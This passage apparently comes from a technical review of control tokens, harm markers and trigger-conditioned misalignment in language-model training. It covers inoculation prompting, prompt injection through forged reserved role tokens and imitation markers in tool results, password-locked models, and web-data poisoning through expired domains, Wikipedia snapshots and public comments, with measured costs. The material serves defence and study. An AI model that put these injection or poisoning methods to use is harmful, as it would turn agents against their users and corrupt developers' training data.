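| Special midtraining, "sandbox mode" | 0.38 | 0.27 |
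| Special midtraining, "simulation mode" | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Special midtraining, "quarantine mode" | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| No special midtraining, plain message | 0.49 | 0.41 |

Anyone who typed "quarantine mode" into the system message could undo the whole benefit in the trained fields. With the real token, misalignment rose to about the level of the model without special midtraining under the same message. The attacker's gain from the token is its misalignment rate minus 0.51, the rate the plain word already produces. Subtracting 0.21 instead would overstate that gain.

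Before the harmful fine-tuning, the plain message and all three mode phrases gave 0.00 in the trained fields and 0.02 on the broader tests, so the behaviour came from the third step, not from the phrases alone. None of these four prompts included the token, so the results do not show whether the token was harmless at that stage.

It is unclear why the plain word works so well. The researchers kept the English word "quarantine" out of the artificial documents, and the token was a single new vocabulary entry with no spelling for the model to read. The model may have connected the word to the token through meaning, because the documents describe a place where researchers isolate and study bad behaviour. The sentence around the word may also contribute, since the mode phrases resemble the system messages of the harmful fine-tuning and the researchers did not try a neutral word in the same sentence.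 However, a later experiment suggests that the choice of word matters. After reinforcement learning that rewarded dangerous advice, "quarantine" worked about as well as the token, while the two other synonyms the researchers tried were weaker.

The same experiment tested a system message saying that the assistant was *not* in quarantine mode, using the real token. Results differed widely between training runs, but every run showed some misaligned behaviour. The token's presence evidently mattered more than the sentence's meaning. A developer who writes a warning such as "ignore the harm token" into a system message may be invoking the token.

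The midtraining documents also explain only part of the token's effect. The researchers trained other models on documents in which the token made an AI system talk about baking or the Golden Gate Bridge. After the harmful fine-tuning, these models were about as misaligned when the token was present as models whose documents described harm. The fine-tuning had tied the behaviour to the token. A token that looks harmless to a reviewer after pretraining can therefore become dangerous if it later appears next to bad examples.

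### Comparison with inoculation prompting

O'Brien and colleagues compared their token with a simpler method, inoculation prompting. The developer adds to each bad training example an ordinary instruction requesting the bad behaviour, then leaves that instruction out when the model is in use. If the instruction already accounts for the behaviour, training should do less to change how the model acts in general.

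In the fine-tuning experiments, inoculation prompting produced fewer misaligned answers in the trained fields than any version of the quarantine token, and about as few on the broader tests. It also preserved harmless traits at least as well. To test this, the researchers rewrote the bad advice in German, capital letters, verse and Shakespearean English and checked whether the style carried over to normal use. German and Shakespearean English carried over equally well with both methods, while verse and capital letters carried over more often with inoculation prompting.

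Reinforcement learning gave more mixed results. When only dangerous advice earned a reward, the quarantine token with the most varied documents was more reliable than inoculation prompting, keeping misalignment low in every run. When the model also earned rewards for following formatting instructions, inoculation prompting did better. The models with the quarantine token then became more misaligned whenever a question came with formatting instructions, so the training had created an additional, unintended trigger.

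The token's benefit did not carry over reliably to other sizes of the same model family. It was inconsistent at 30 billion parameters, and at 550 billion, misalignment fell on the broader tests but hardly at all in the trained fields. This may be because the researchers tuned their settings on the 120-billion-parameter model. More documents did not help either. In a separate series of runs, misalignment in the trained fields was lowest, at 0.26, with 300 million tokens of documents and rose to 0.38 with 1.8 billion. A developer who measures a token on a small trial model should therefore not assume the figure will hold for the full run.

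### Cues that resemble the training data

The leak is not unique to this token. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied models that behave well on standard tests but badly when a prompt resembles their bad training examples. It started from emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model on one narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects.

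Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to three general questions, but when they changed "bored on a road trip" to "bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. In another experiment, they mixed insecure code with harmless conversations. Even with 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to at most 0.4% of ordinary questions. When they added a system message with an instruction to format answers as a Python string, the rate rose to 25.0%.

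Later training on 10,000 examples of good conversation weakened the effect. The rate with the coding message fell to 0.41%, which was still about ten times the rate without the message. Post-training can therefore make a trigger much less useful without removing it.

Inoculation prompting also left cues behind, in one case a much stronger one. The researchers used a dataset that teaches GPT-4.1 to adopt Hitler's persona when a request asks for a certain answer format. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of answers to such requests. They then added an instruction during training to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. In most runs, the persona disappeared or nearly disappeared when the instruction was removed. With the instruction present, the rate was close to 100%. An instruction never to adopt an unexpected character also brought the persona back in some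 runs. With a differently worded inoculation prompt, only close imitations of that prompt brought it back, so which instructions act as cues depends a good deal on the inoculation prompt's wording.

Conditions closer to those of a large developer reduced the problem. When GPT-4.1 was trained on its own answers, 11.6% of its responses to the inoculation prompt were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. In a separate DeepSeek-V3.1 experiment, training on written-out reasoning along with the answers lowered the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Dubiński and colleagues also cite a report by Anthropic researchers that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in the company's own reinforcement learning. Those tests left out the inoculation prompt, so they measure the benefit in normal use, not how much misalignment someone could still trigger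 by supplying the prompt.

### Clean data can strengthen a trigger

Harmful examples can have a larger effect when clean text makes up more of the training data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases of this in *Homeopathic Learning*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on examples of an assistant gaming the grading of small tasks, each under an inoculation prompt. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under the prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When only 20% of the examples were bad and the rest were honest answers to similar tasks under a normal system message, the rate was 15.7% under the inoculation prompt and 4.5% under the normal message. The figures for the trained models are averages over three runs, each measured at the point where the rate under the inoculation prompt was highest.

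The researchers' explanation is that clean examples provide a contrast. If every example contains both the task and the trigger, the model cannot tell which of them goes with the bad behaviour. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger settle the question. Their simplified statistical model gives the fraction L of the unwanted trait that appears when the trigger is present:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

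Here n_p is the number of bad examples, n_c is the number of clean examples, and q is the similarity of the clean tasks to the bad ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the resistance to linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 for 5,000 bad examples and no clean data. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind raises L to 0.76. Adding unrelated clean data (q = 0) leaves it at 0.03.

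This agrees fairly well with another of their experiments, in which the trait was answering in German and the trigger was the name Michael. The trait never appeared after training on 5,000 bad examples alone, but after the researchers added 100,000 clean examples, it appeared in 72% of answers to prompts with the name. In the experiment on gaming the grading, unrelated data had a smaller effect than similar data. The rate was 9.7% with general instructions in place of the honest answers, and 6.0% with mathematics problems.

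Control tokens create the same contrast on purpose. A developer who puts a bad token before some sentences and a good token before similar ones helps the model attribute the difference to the tokens. A small-model trial that uses only the marked harmful text could therefore underestimate what the token unlocks, so the trial data should also include the clean text that will surround the harmful text in the real run. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models and did not test pretraining, so it is unclear how far their result applies to it.

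### Would the harmful text be reachable anyway?

A harm token makes harmful text easier to elicit because it groups harmful examples under one short string that works on many subjects. A developer can argue that the text was already in the corpus and that a skilled attacker would find a prompt that makes a model trained without markers reproduce it, but the token lets attackers without that skill do the same.

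The evidence is mixed on whether a control token gives an attacker more than they could get from a model trained without it. In the quarantine experiment, the token brought misalignment back to roughly the level of the model without special midtraining, and an ordinary word also restored much of the misalignment. Even markers that a developer never installed can steer a model, as Wikipedia's address did in the toxicity test by Gao and colleagues, but the effect was larger in the model trained on addresses. In the experiment with Hitler's persona, the behaviour rose from 31% without inoculation to nearly 100% with the inoculation prompt, so separating the behaviour had made it more reliable for anyone who knew the prompt.

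The formula for rare text suggests that the defence is likely to hold when an ordinary prompt can already elicit the bad text. Insults are easy to request in plain words, so p(bad | c) is already high for a good prompt and the token adds little. But a classifier may also pick out text that an attacker would find hard to describe, such as code with a subtle flaw that looks like any other code. A token for that category could let the attacker request text that no ordinary prompt describes well.

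The attacker's gain compares prompts on one model, so it cannot settle the argument alone. The defence of markers depends on a comparison with a second model, trained on the same text without them. To test it, a developer would train both models and search equally hard for the most effective attack on each. Suppose the marked model gives harmful answers to 40% of requests with its token, as in the first example, and the unmarked model does so for 35% with its best prompt. The markers have then added 5 percentage points for a determined attacker. If the unmarked model also gives harmful answers to 12% of requests with no special prompt, compared with 5% for the marked one, the markers have lowered the rate in ordinary use by 7 points.

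Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on the harm. Most developers would accept it for rude language, since ordinary requests are far more common than attacks. But a single attack that gets help with a weapon may matter more than thousands of slightly cleaner conversations. A developer should first ask whether the model needs to learn from material that dangerous at all.

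## Restrict who can send a control token to the model

A control token helps an attacker only if the attacker can get it into the model's context. With a hosted model, every request passes through the developer's software first, so the developer can try to block the token. This is easier with a reserved token, because the server can control whether typed characters ever turn into it. A plain-text marker such as "Quality: high" becomes the same ordinary tokens whoever writes it. The server can delete the string, but this damages legitimate documents that contain the phrase and misses close variants.

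### From typed characters to token numbers

Suppose a user types the exact characters of a reserved harm token into a chat. On a typical server, three things happen:

1. The server inserts the message into the chat template, together with the system message and earlier turns, which gives one long string.
2. The tokenizer searches the string for the spellings of reserved tokens and replaces each with its single number.
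3. The tokenizer cuts the rest into ordinary pieces and replaces those with their numbers.

The string does not record who wrote which part, so step 2 treats the user's characters the same way as the template's. If the server skips step 2 for the user's text, step 3 turns the same characters into several ordinary pieces. Zhan and colleagues tested six markers in the default setup of vLLM, a common program for serving models. All six reached the model as reserved tokens, from both user messages and tool results. Some hosted services avoid the problem by rejecting messages that contain such spellings.

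A reserved token can also enter the context through the model's own output. In *Little Bobby ‹|endoftext|›*, Carlini (2023) describes asking GPT-4 for help with code and getting an answer that suddenly turned to obesity. The model had written the end-of-text token, which separates documents in pretraining, and then started a new document. The model ignored the same token when a user typed it, but filtering the input did not stop the model from generating the token itself. Carlini guessed that the chat software stopped only at a newer end-of-conversation token. OpenAI was not worried that anyone would exploit the bug, and Carlini agreed that it was hardly an exploit.

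### What the reserved token adds to an attack

Zhan and colleagues measured how much of an attack's success comes from the reserved token and how much from its spelling. They studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The attacker also surrounded the instructions with forged role markers, the reserved tokens that separate speakers in a chat template. The test cases came from InjecAgent, a benchmark in which an agent reads a poisoned tool result and the attack succeeds if the agent's next step calls the attacker's tool. Each case allowed one attempt, and the researchers ran 400 cases of each attack type three to five times.

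All versions of a case with forged markers contained exactly the same characters. In one version the markers reached the model as reserved tokens, and in another as ordinary pieces. Splitting the markers also adds 7 to 33 tokens to the prompt, which could disturb the model for unrelated reasons. The researchers therefore made a control version that kept the reserved tokens and gained the same number of extra tokens by cutting up ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result. The value of the reserved tokens is the difference in attack success rate (ASR) between the two versions of equal length:

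Δ = ASR(reserved tokens, extra length) − ASR(ordinary pieces)

The table gives success rates in percent and Δ in percentage points. The "no markers" column shows results for the same hidden instruction with speakers named in plain words.

| Model | Attack | Reserved tokens, extra length | Ordinary pieces | No markers | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct harm | 97.8 | 39.7 | 51.6 | 58.2 |
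| Llama-3.1-8B | Data stealing | 99.2 | 49.1 | 53.4 | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | Direct harm | 71.1 | 11.1 | 0.0 | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | Data stealing | 92.7 | 27.2 | 8.0 | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Direct harm | 84.8 | 26.2 | 31.1 | 58.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Data stealing | 78.6 | 39.3 | 57.8 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Direct harm | 83.4 | 75.3 | 20.4 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Data stealing | 90.0 | 89.5 | 41.6 | 0.5 |

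Splitting the forged markers into ordinary pieces lowered attack success by 39 to 66 points on three of the four model families. Almost none of this drop came from the extra length, which changed the success rate by at most 1.7 points. On Llama-3.1, attacks with split markers succeeded less often than attacks with no markers.

Qwen3-8B is the exception because it can infer from the spelling of the split markers that a new turn seems to have begun. Capitalizing one letter of each marker lowered the attack's success rate by 39 points on this model and by less than 10 on the others. The model makes this inference in the reasoning it writes before it acts. When the researchers switched that reasoning off, success with ordinary pieces fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, and Δ rose to about 50 points. Testing an encoding on one model in one mode could therefore give a misleading result for another model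 or mode.

The researchers also replaced only the vector at the marker's position. On Llama-3.1, replacing it with the average of the vectors for the marker's ordinary pieces lowered direct-harm success from 98.2% to 58.4%, while using the vector of a different reserved token lowered it only to 96.1%. Reserved tokens can evidently substitute for one another to some extent, so a server that filters out only the most sensitive one may leave others that still work.

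The effect was smaller in AgentDojo, a benchmark of longer tasks where an attack counts only if it achieves its goal. Δ was 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-32B. Attackers can also adapt by using alternative spellings that the encoding does not affect. The best spellings the researchers found came within 1.6 to 12.2 points of the undefended attack on direct harm.

### Imitations that contain no reserved token

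*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* tests whether an attacker needs the reserved token. Edelman and colleagues placed imitation markers in tool results and had the server encode them as ordinary text. The injected text also copied the style of a real exchange between a user and a model. Some models refuse a harmful task whoever asks, so the researchers measured how often each model carried out the task for a real user and divided the injection's success rate by that figure.

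| Model | Ratio | Carried out when injected | Carried out for a real user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 103.6% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.3% | 45.2% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 47.8% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% | 61.7% | 66.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.9% | 43.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.1% | 22.0% | 34.8% |

These figures come from AgentDojo's office tasks. A ratio near 100% means the model obeyed the forged user about as often as the real one. The figure above 100% is within the margin of error of 100%. In a simpler set of tasks, where most of the injected requests were ones a user might make, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on five of six models and 72.5% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

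These tests favored the attacker by allowing any characters in a tool result. A repeat of the AgentDojo test used stricter output formats. With the benchmark's default format, the attack reached a ratio of 86.6% on GPT-5.4 but failed on Claude Opus 5. With another common format, which marks quotation marks and line breaks as data, it reached 82.6% on GPT-5.4 and 83.6% on Claude Opus 5. A strict format therefore helps in some combinations of format and model, but the developer has to test each one.

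Models can be fooled by imitations because they infer the speaker from several cues. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports that when a text's style and its role markers disagree, style has the stronger effect inside the model. Edelman and colleagues found that models use a mixture of cues, which differs from model to model. They also tried to remove the weakness from Qwen3.5-27B through training. After training against misleading style, the model was still fooled every time by imitations of its own chat format. Training against imitation markers fixed this, but misleading style still fooled the model every time.

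The two sets of results are compatible. Zhan and colleagues show that a given forged text is much less effective on most models when the reserved tokens are removed. Edelman and colleagues show that a well-made imitation can succeed without those tokens, which also fits the success of the adaptive search. Edelman and colleagues did not test the same text with real reserved tokens, so their ratios don't measure how much those tokens would have added. They attribute the stronger attack to imitating structure and content together, but the models also differ. The encoding is therefore worth having, but it will not stop a determined attacker by itself.

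Both studies concern role markers, whose authority comes mostly from post-training. Zhan and colleagues compared three models with their base versions. None of the base versions preferred reserved markers, and post-training strengthened the preference in every pair. Applying these results to control tokens from pretraining is therefore an inference, and the gap between a reserved token and its spelled-out form could be smaller or larger than for role markers. A harm token that never appears in post-training doesn't get this strengthening, but its spelled-out form may also be weaker than a role marker's. If that spelling never appears as ordinary text in the training data, the model can't have learned to link it with harmful content, and splitting the token should remove most of its effect. Splitting may remove less if the token's name describes its meaning, because an ordinary word can work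 as a cue without the token, as "quarantine" did. The fixed-text comparison can determine how much splitting weakens a particular token, and it needs only the developer's own tokenizer and test set.

### Encode untrusted text without reserved tokens

The easiest safeguard is to make sure untrusted text never turns into a reserved token. Untrusted text means everything the developer's own code did not generate, including user messages, customers' system messages, uploaded files, web pages and tool results.

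Hugging Face's tokenizers, which most open-weight models use, have a setting that encodes the spellings of special tokens as ordinary text, but it applies only to tokens that the configuration file declares special. Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face and found 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of them, covering 255 models, the setting misses tokens that mark tool calls, tool results or reasoning. Forged text made only from such tokens still gained 9.4 to 19.9 points from being encoded as reserved tokens rather than ordinary text. A developer who adds a harm token to the vocabulary without declaring it special would leave the same gap and get no error message.

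The researchers propose an encoder that handles trusted and untrusted text separately. For untrusted text, it uses a copy of the tokenizer without the step that searches for reserved spellings and keeps every other step. On 545 ordinary tool outputs from AgentDojo, this changed no token at all. Three mistakes can spoil it:

- A programmer may call the innermost part of the tokenizer directly to avoid the search step. This also skips the preparation of the text, so leading spaces and some accents disappear and emoji produce nothing. Tests with plain English markers do not reveal the fault.
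- A few tokenizers, such as Kimi-K2's, keep some reserved tokens inside the ordinary vocabulary, where the normal merging of characters can produce them. These need an encoder that explicitly excludes those numbers.
- A later program may turn the finished sequence back into text and tokenize it again as one string. The split markers then become reserved tokens again.

This control stops typed characters from becoming the real token, but it does not stop imitations or plain-text markers. Its failures do not appear in an ordinary log, so the server has to log token numbers. A simple test is to send every reserved spelling in the inventory through every channel and count the reserved token numbers that arrive. The test should include accented text and emoji, and should run again after each update of the serving software.

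### Let only trusted code add control tokens

Most developers who train with control tokens also want to use some of them, so the server needs a safe way to add them. After the server encodes the untrusted text, a small piece of trusted code can insert the token's number directly. This code should use a list of the tokens allowed in each kind of request. For the office assistant in the inventory example, the list would allow the quality label but never the harm token.

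Restricting access closes routes that the encoder does not cover. Some serving programs accept token numbers or vectors instead of text, which is how Zhan and colleagues ran their experiments. If a developer offers customers such an interface, a customer can send any reserved token without typing it. A customer who is allowed to supply their own chat template can do the same. Only the trusted code should have access to these functions.

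The control depends on knowing which text is untrusted, and that information is easy to lose. An agent may read a web page, save a summary in its notes and load the notes the next day as part of its instructions. If the software then treats the notes as trusted, the page's author can get the tokenizer's reserved tokens into the model's input. The server can detect this by comparing the reserved tokens in the final sequence with a record of those that the trusted code and the chat template inserted. Any extra reserved tokens came from another source.

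No equivalent check exists for plain-text markers. "Quality: high" may come from the trusted code or from a product review, and its token IDs are the same in both cases. Trusted code can still guarantee that the sequence includes the developer's preferred label, but it can't rule out a contrary one elsewhere in the text.

### Block the model from writing control tokens

The server can set a control token's probability to zero each time the model chooses its next token, as Korbak and colleagues did. This matters most for a model that learned to predict control tokens during training.

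Blocking the model from generating control tokens stops an attacker who cannot type a token but can get the model to write it, as happened in Carlini's example. The blocklist should include tokens left over from pretraining that the finished product no longer uses, such as end-of-document markers. The model still has trained vectors for these tokens, and the chat software may have no rule for them.

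The model can also spell out the control token in ordinary tokens, which don't use its reserved vector in the current answer. But the server usually resends the whole conversation on the next turn. If it converts the earlier answer to text and tokenizes it with the template, the spelling becomes the real control token. The model's earlier answers therefore count as untrusted text.

The usual sign that blocking has failed is an abrupt change of subject, tone or language within an answer. The server can look for earlier signs by recording the token's probability before setting it to zero. If the model often nearly writes the harm token in one customer's conversations, someone may be trying to make it write the token. A design that uses the probability as a warning signal, like the safety tag of Maini and colleagues, has to read the value before blocking.

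### Mark the source outside the text

In the designs above, information about the source travels in the same stream as the text. A developer can instead add it to each token's vector:

vₜ = e(xₜ) + r(sₜ)

Here e(xₜ) is the usual vector of the token at position t, and r(sₜ) is a vector for the source sₜ, such as user, developer or tool. The server sets sₜ, and no sequence of characters can change it. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* lists two proposals for such role embeddings, one design that leaves gaps in the position numbers between messages, and one that gives each role its own stream. Their developers report better resistance to prompt injection, but none of them tested forged markers. A vector like r(sₜ) could also carry a quality or harm label in place of a control token, although these proposals concern only roles.

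This makes a forged label impossible, but the model may still ignore the label and judge by the text. Edelman and colleagues show why with a small model that they constructed by hand. To find out who wrote the previous message, it looks for the position j with the highest score:

score(j) = κj + β(nⱼ + sⱼ + ηfⱼ)

The value nⱼ is 1 if the token at j is a role word such as "user" or "tool", and sⱼ and fⱼ measure whether a real or an imitation start marker comes just before it. The constant β weights these signs, κ favours recent positions, and η sets how much an imitation counts. At η = 0, the model provably always finds the true speaker. At η = 1, it follows the most recent marker, whether real or imitation. But if the training data contain no imitation markers, fⱼ is always zero and every value of η gives the same predictions, so training does not favour the safe value, η = 0.

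The same reasoning applies to role embeddings. If the style of the text and the source vector always agree in training, the model can do well without using the vector. The developer has to include examples in which the two disagree and reward the answer that follows the vector. To check whether the model uses the vector, a tester can change only the source vector of a text and see whether the model treats the text differently. Role embeddings also have to be in place before training, so they are of little use for a finished model.

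### Monitor internal signals

A model that has mistaken a web page for its user may show this in its internal activity before it acts. The server tracks where each piece of text came from, so it can check for a mismatch. Edelman and colleagues first tried asking the model who had sent a passage. This identified every injection that fooled the model, until they added an instruction to the injected text about how to answer such questions. Asking then identified almost none of the injections with Gemma 4 31B and 25% with Qwen3.5-27B.

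They had more success with role probes. A probe is a simple formula that estimates something about the model's state from its internal activity. Theirs uses a weighted sum to estimate whether the model treats each token as tool output. They trained the probes on artificial conversations filled with random tokens, so that the probes could not rely on style to identify the role. The server raises an alarm if the probe scores any token in a tool result as unlikely to be tool output. Using the highest score instead of the average prevents an attacker from hiding an injection in a long harmless text.

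On both models, the probes detected more than 99% of the injections that had fooled the model at least once, with no false alarms in about 2,150 clean conversations. Even with no false alarms in a sample of that size, the true rate could still be about 0.14%, or 1,400 false alarms per million clean conversations.

The result also depends on the probe's design. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) adapted an earlier kind of probe, trained on single messages, and reported scores between 0.63 and 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. That was an exploratory test of a somewhat different task, but scores in this range would be too low for automatic blocking. Edelman and colleagues also found that probes of the earlier kind did worse than their own, even with the best of more than 100 settings.

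Role probes detect only attacks that make the model misidentify who wrote a text. They would miss a user who sends a harm token in their own message, since the model correctly identifies the author. For that case, a developer could train another probe on the same texts with and without the token, to detect the state that the token produces in the model. This probe might also catch ordinary words that have the same effect. None of these studies tried this, so it would need its own tests. A failing monitor gives no warning, so the developer can discover the failure only by regularly sending known attacks through the live system and checking that they set off the alarm.

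### Secret tokens as passwords

A developer might also keep the token secret, like a password. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *SudoLM* by training models to answer medical questions only when the system message contained a key of ten random tokens, and to refuse otherwise. The Llama 3 model correctly answered or refused 99.8% of the time. The researchers then tried ten wrong keys at each of three lengths, and the models refused every protected question.

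An attacker can't realistically guess such a key, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ keys of ten tokens. A single reserved token is much weaker, because an attacker who can send token numbers needs at most 100,000 attempts. The test with wrong keys covers only guessing, so it doesn't show whether an attacker could succeed by rewording the question instead.

A leak is the more likely problem. The key is sent with every authorised request, so it may end up in logs, in customers' code or in an answer that repeats the system message. The server cannot easily block the model from writing a key made of ordinary tokens, since the model needs those tokens for other text. Liu and colleagues warn about leaks and note that their key is fixed. To replace it, the developer would have to retrain the model.

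Fine-tuning can bypass a password even if the password stays secret. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* describes models that imitate a weaker model unless they are given a password. The models were fine-tuned on good answers without the password. For tasks with long answers, such as programming, a single example often restored most of the hidden ability, while multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred. Training on one subject also unlocked others, even when each had its own password. Without good examples, reinforcement learning often worked if the locked model sometimes found a right answer by itself.

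Those models learned their passwords in fine-tuning, and a lock learned in pretraining might be harder to remove. The researchers tested this with small models of 18 million parameters that learned the password from the start of training. Unlocking them took two to four times as much data, which was still not much. This is their closest test to a control token in pretraining, although the task was an artificial one with short number sequences. People without access to the weights can also use this attack if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service.

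Later designs take the password out of the ordinary text. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) keeps the key token out of the public vocabulary and uses a small separate component to check for it at the first position only. The result determines which of several adapters (small sets of extra weights) the component switches on, including one that reveals private data and one that masks it. Text elsewhere in the prompt cannot affect the choice. A stolen key works until the operator revokes it, which requires a new key vector and a short retraining of the component but no change to the model. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) also puts the check inside the model, and scrambles the model's internal activity when the key is missing. The protection claimed by Shaaban and Elmahallawy assumes a hosted service whose users see only the answers.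 In that setting, an ordinary account system could provide much of the same protection by choosing the adapter according to who has logged in.

### When someone else holds the weights

A person who has downloaded the weights runs the model with their own software, so they can send token numbers directly, leave out the blocking and switch off the monitor. If the model uses role embeddings, they also choose the source vector. A secret key only delays them until they have fine-tuned the model. The same applies to a thief who copies the weights of a hosted model. *The Fragility of Trigger-Tag Mechanisms for Misuse Detection in Open-Weight LLMs* (Aremu, Baser and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that tags meant to signal misuse are not reliable once the attacker controls the model or its output.

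*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to keep some of a model's abilities behind a key even after its weights are released. The key is a list of instructions for rearranging about 5% of the weights. Anyone can run the published arrangement, and someone with the key can rearrange the weights to get a model with additional abilities. The researchers train both arrangements together from the start, which can take as little as 5% more computation. They then teach the private material to the rearranged model and penalise changes in the public one.

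The main security test used 400 invented biographies as the private material. The rearranged model recalled all of them, and the public model recalled none. When an attacker fine-tuned the public model on half of the biographies, it learned those but recalled none of the other half, even after 100 passes through the data. Attackers who knew up to 90% of the key also recovered almost nothing.

This is better than a password in the prompt, but the test was a fairly easy one for the defence. An invented person's salary cannot be deduced from facts about 200 others, whereas practice on one kind of programming problem helps with the next. The password experiments tested skills, which El Feghali and colleagues did not try to extract. Their models had only 180 million and 650 million parameters. The researchers offer no proof of security, and a simple test of the weights could partly identify which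 ones the key moves. A leaked key would also unlock every copy already downloaded, since the developer cannot change those files.

For now, a developer who plans to release the weights should assume that anyone can use every control token in the inventory, because no server will restrict who sends them. If an attacker would gain too much from this, the remaining option is to keep the model from learning the capability during training.

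## Estimate whether poisoned web text can plant a trigger

Restricting who may send a control token doesn't protect against a trigger the developer doesn't know about. An attacker can plant such a trigger through web text only if the text enters the training corpus, there is enough of it, and the behaviour survives post-training. Researchers have measured all three, but mostly in separate experiments with different models and kinds of bad behaviour, so a reviewer can't simply multiply the published figures.

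This risk exists with or without control tokens, but labeling poor text instead of deleting it makes poisoning easier, because pages that a filter would have removed stay in the corpus.

### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, were the first to demonstrate that an outsider could get chosen content into large training sets. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, so everyone who uses them has to download the images again. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and serve something else. The researchers calculated that $60 would buy control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each contain hundreds of millions of images. They bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests, without serving altered images. In six months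 they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

This attack matters less for text. Most large text corpora come from Common Crawl, a public archive that stores the pages themselves, so the new owner of a domain can't change what the archive already holds. But the next crawl will collect whatever the new owner has put on the domain.

The researchers' second attack targeted Wikipedia. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots, and the program that creates these snapshots visits articles in a predictable order. An attacker can edit a page shortly before the program reaches it, and the snapshot keeps the edit permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated that attackers could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way.

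How much that matters depends on Wikipedia's share of the corpus. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando et al., 2024) used an open corpus in which that share was 4.3% and concluded that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of the training data. In the newer Dolma 3 corpus, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of documents. By the same calculation, an attacker could poison about 0.004% of Dolma 3's documents, although counting documents understates the weight of long articles.

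Fairly simple measures can counter both attacks. A dataset's maintainer can publish a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone changes the content. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets adopted these checks after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. Wikipedia could randomise the order in which it snapshots articles, or hold back recent edits until moderators have had time to act.

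### Public comments

An attacker who wants to reach the rest of the web can post comments on pages that belong to other people. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how many such comments would end up in a training corpus. They posted nothing on real websites. They took stored pages from a recent Common Crawl release, replaced existing comments with their own text, averaging 37.5 words, and ran the text extraction and filters that produced Dolma 3. The estimate is a product of three measured shares:

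p = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

Of about 182,000 pages, 3.4% had comments. When a comment was planted on a page, it survived the conversion to plain text 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of the pages where it survived passed all the filters. An attacker who tries random pages from the crawl therefore succeeds on about 0.13% of them, and would need to try about 186,000 pages to plant 250 poisoned documents, the number discussed below.

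That figure overstates the work, since 96.6% of those pages have no comments. An attacker who skips them has to post only 250/(0.719 × 0.055), or about 6,300 comments. But the remaining 3.4% includes every page on which the researchers detected a comment system, and their breakdown by platform suggests that at most 23% of those pages accept comments from people without an account. An attacker who never registers would have to search about 820,000 pages to find places for the same 6,300 comments. Spam protection on the websites would block some of these comments, an effect that a simulation on stored pages can't show.

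The 5.5% pass rate is the combined result of three filters. Simple rules on features such as length and repetition passed 28.8% of pages, a language check passed 40.4% of the remainder, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of what was left. Pages with their original comments passed at a similar overall rate (7.2%), so whether a page passed evidently depended on the page itself and not the comment. This may be why the researchers gained little when they had GPT-4.1 rewrite the comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had survived.

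A developer who keeps the pages that fail the quality classifier and marks them "low" removes the last filter. On these figures, 11.6% of pages would survive instead of 5.5%, and the attacker would need about 88,000 pages instead of 186,000. The poisoned page would carry the "low" marker, so the trigger might be weaker when the marker is absent, but nobody has measured this.

Adverts failed completely as a way to get text into Common Crawl, although they look like a simpler means of buying space on many websites. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in the crawl and found no text adverts. Almost 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because the advert loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most adverts appeared in separate frames whose text the crawler doesn't collect. The little advertising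 text that got through came from the advertising platforms, not from advertisers.

### What rewriting removes

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this on several kinds of poison, using at least 250 documents for each. After GPT-4o-mini paraphrased the documents, strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of them and word-for-word repetitions of an instruction in 1.0%. When the poison was a harmful answer tied to a trigger, the harmful content survived in 70.0% of documents but the trigger in only 6.7%. Plain claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3%.

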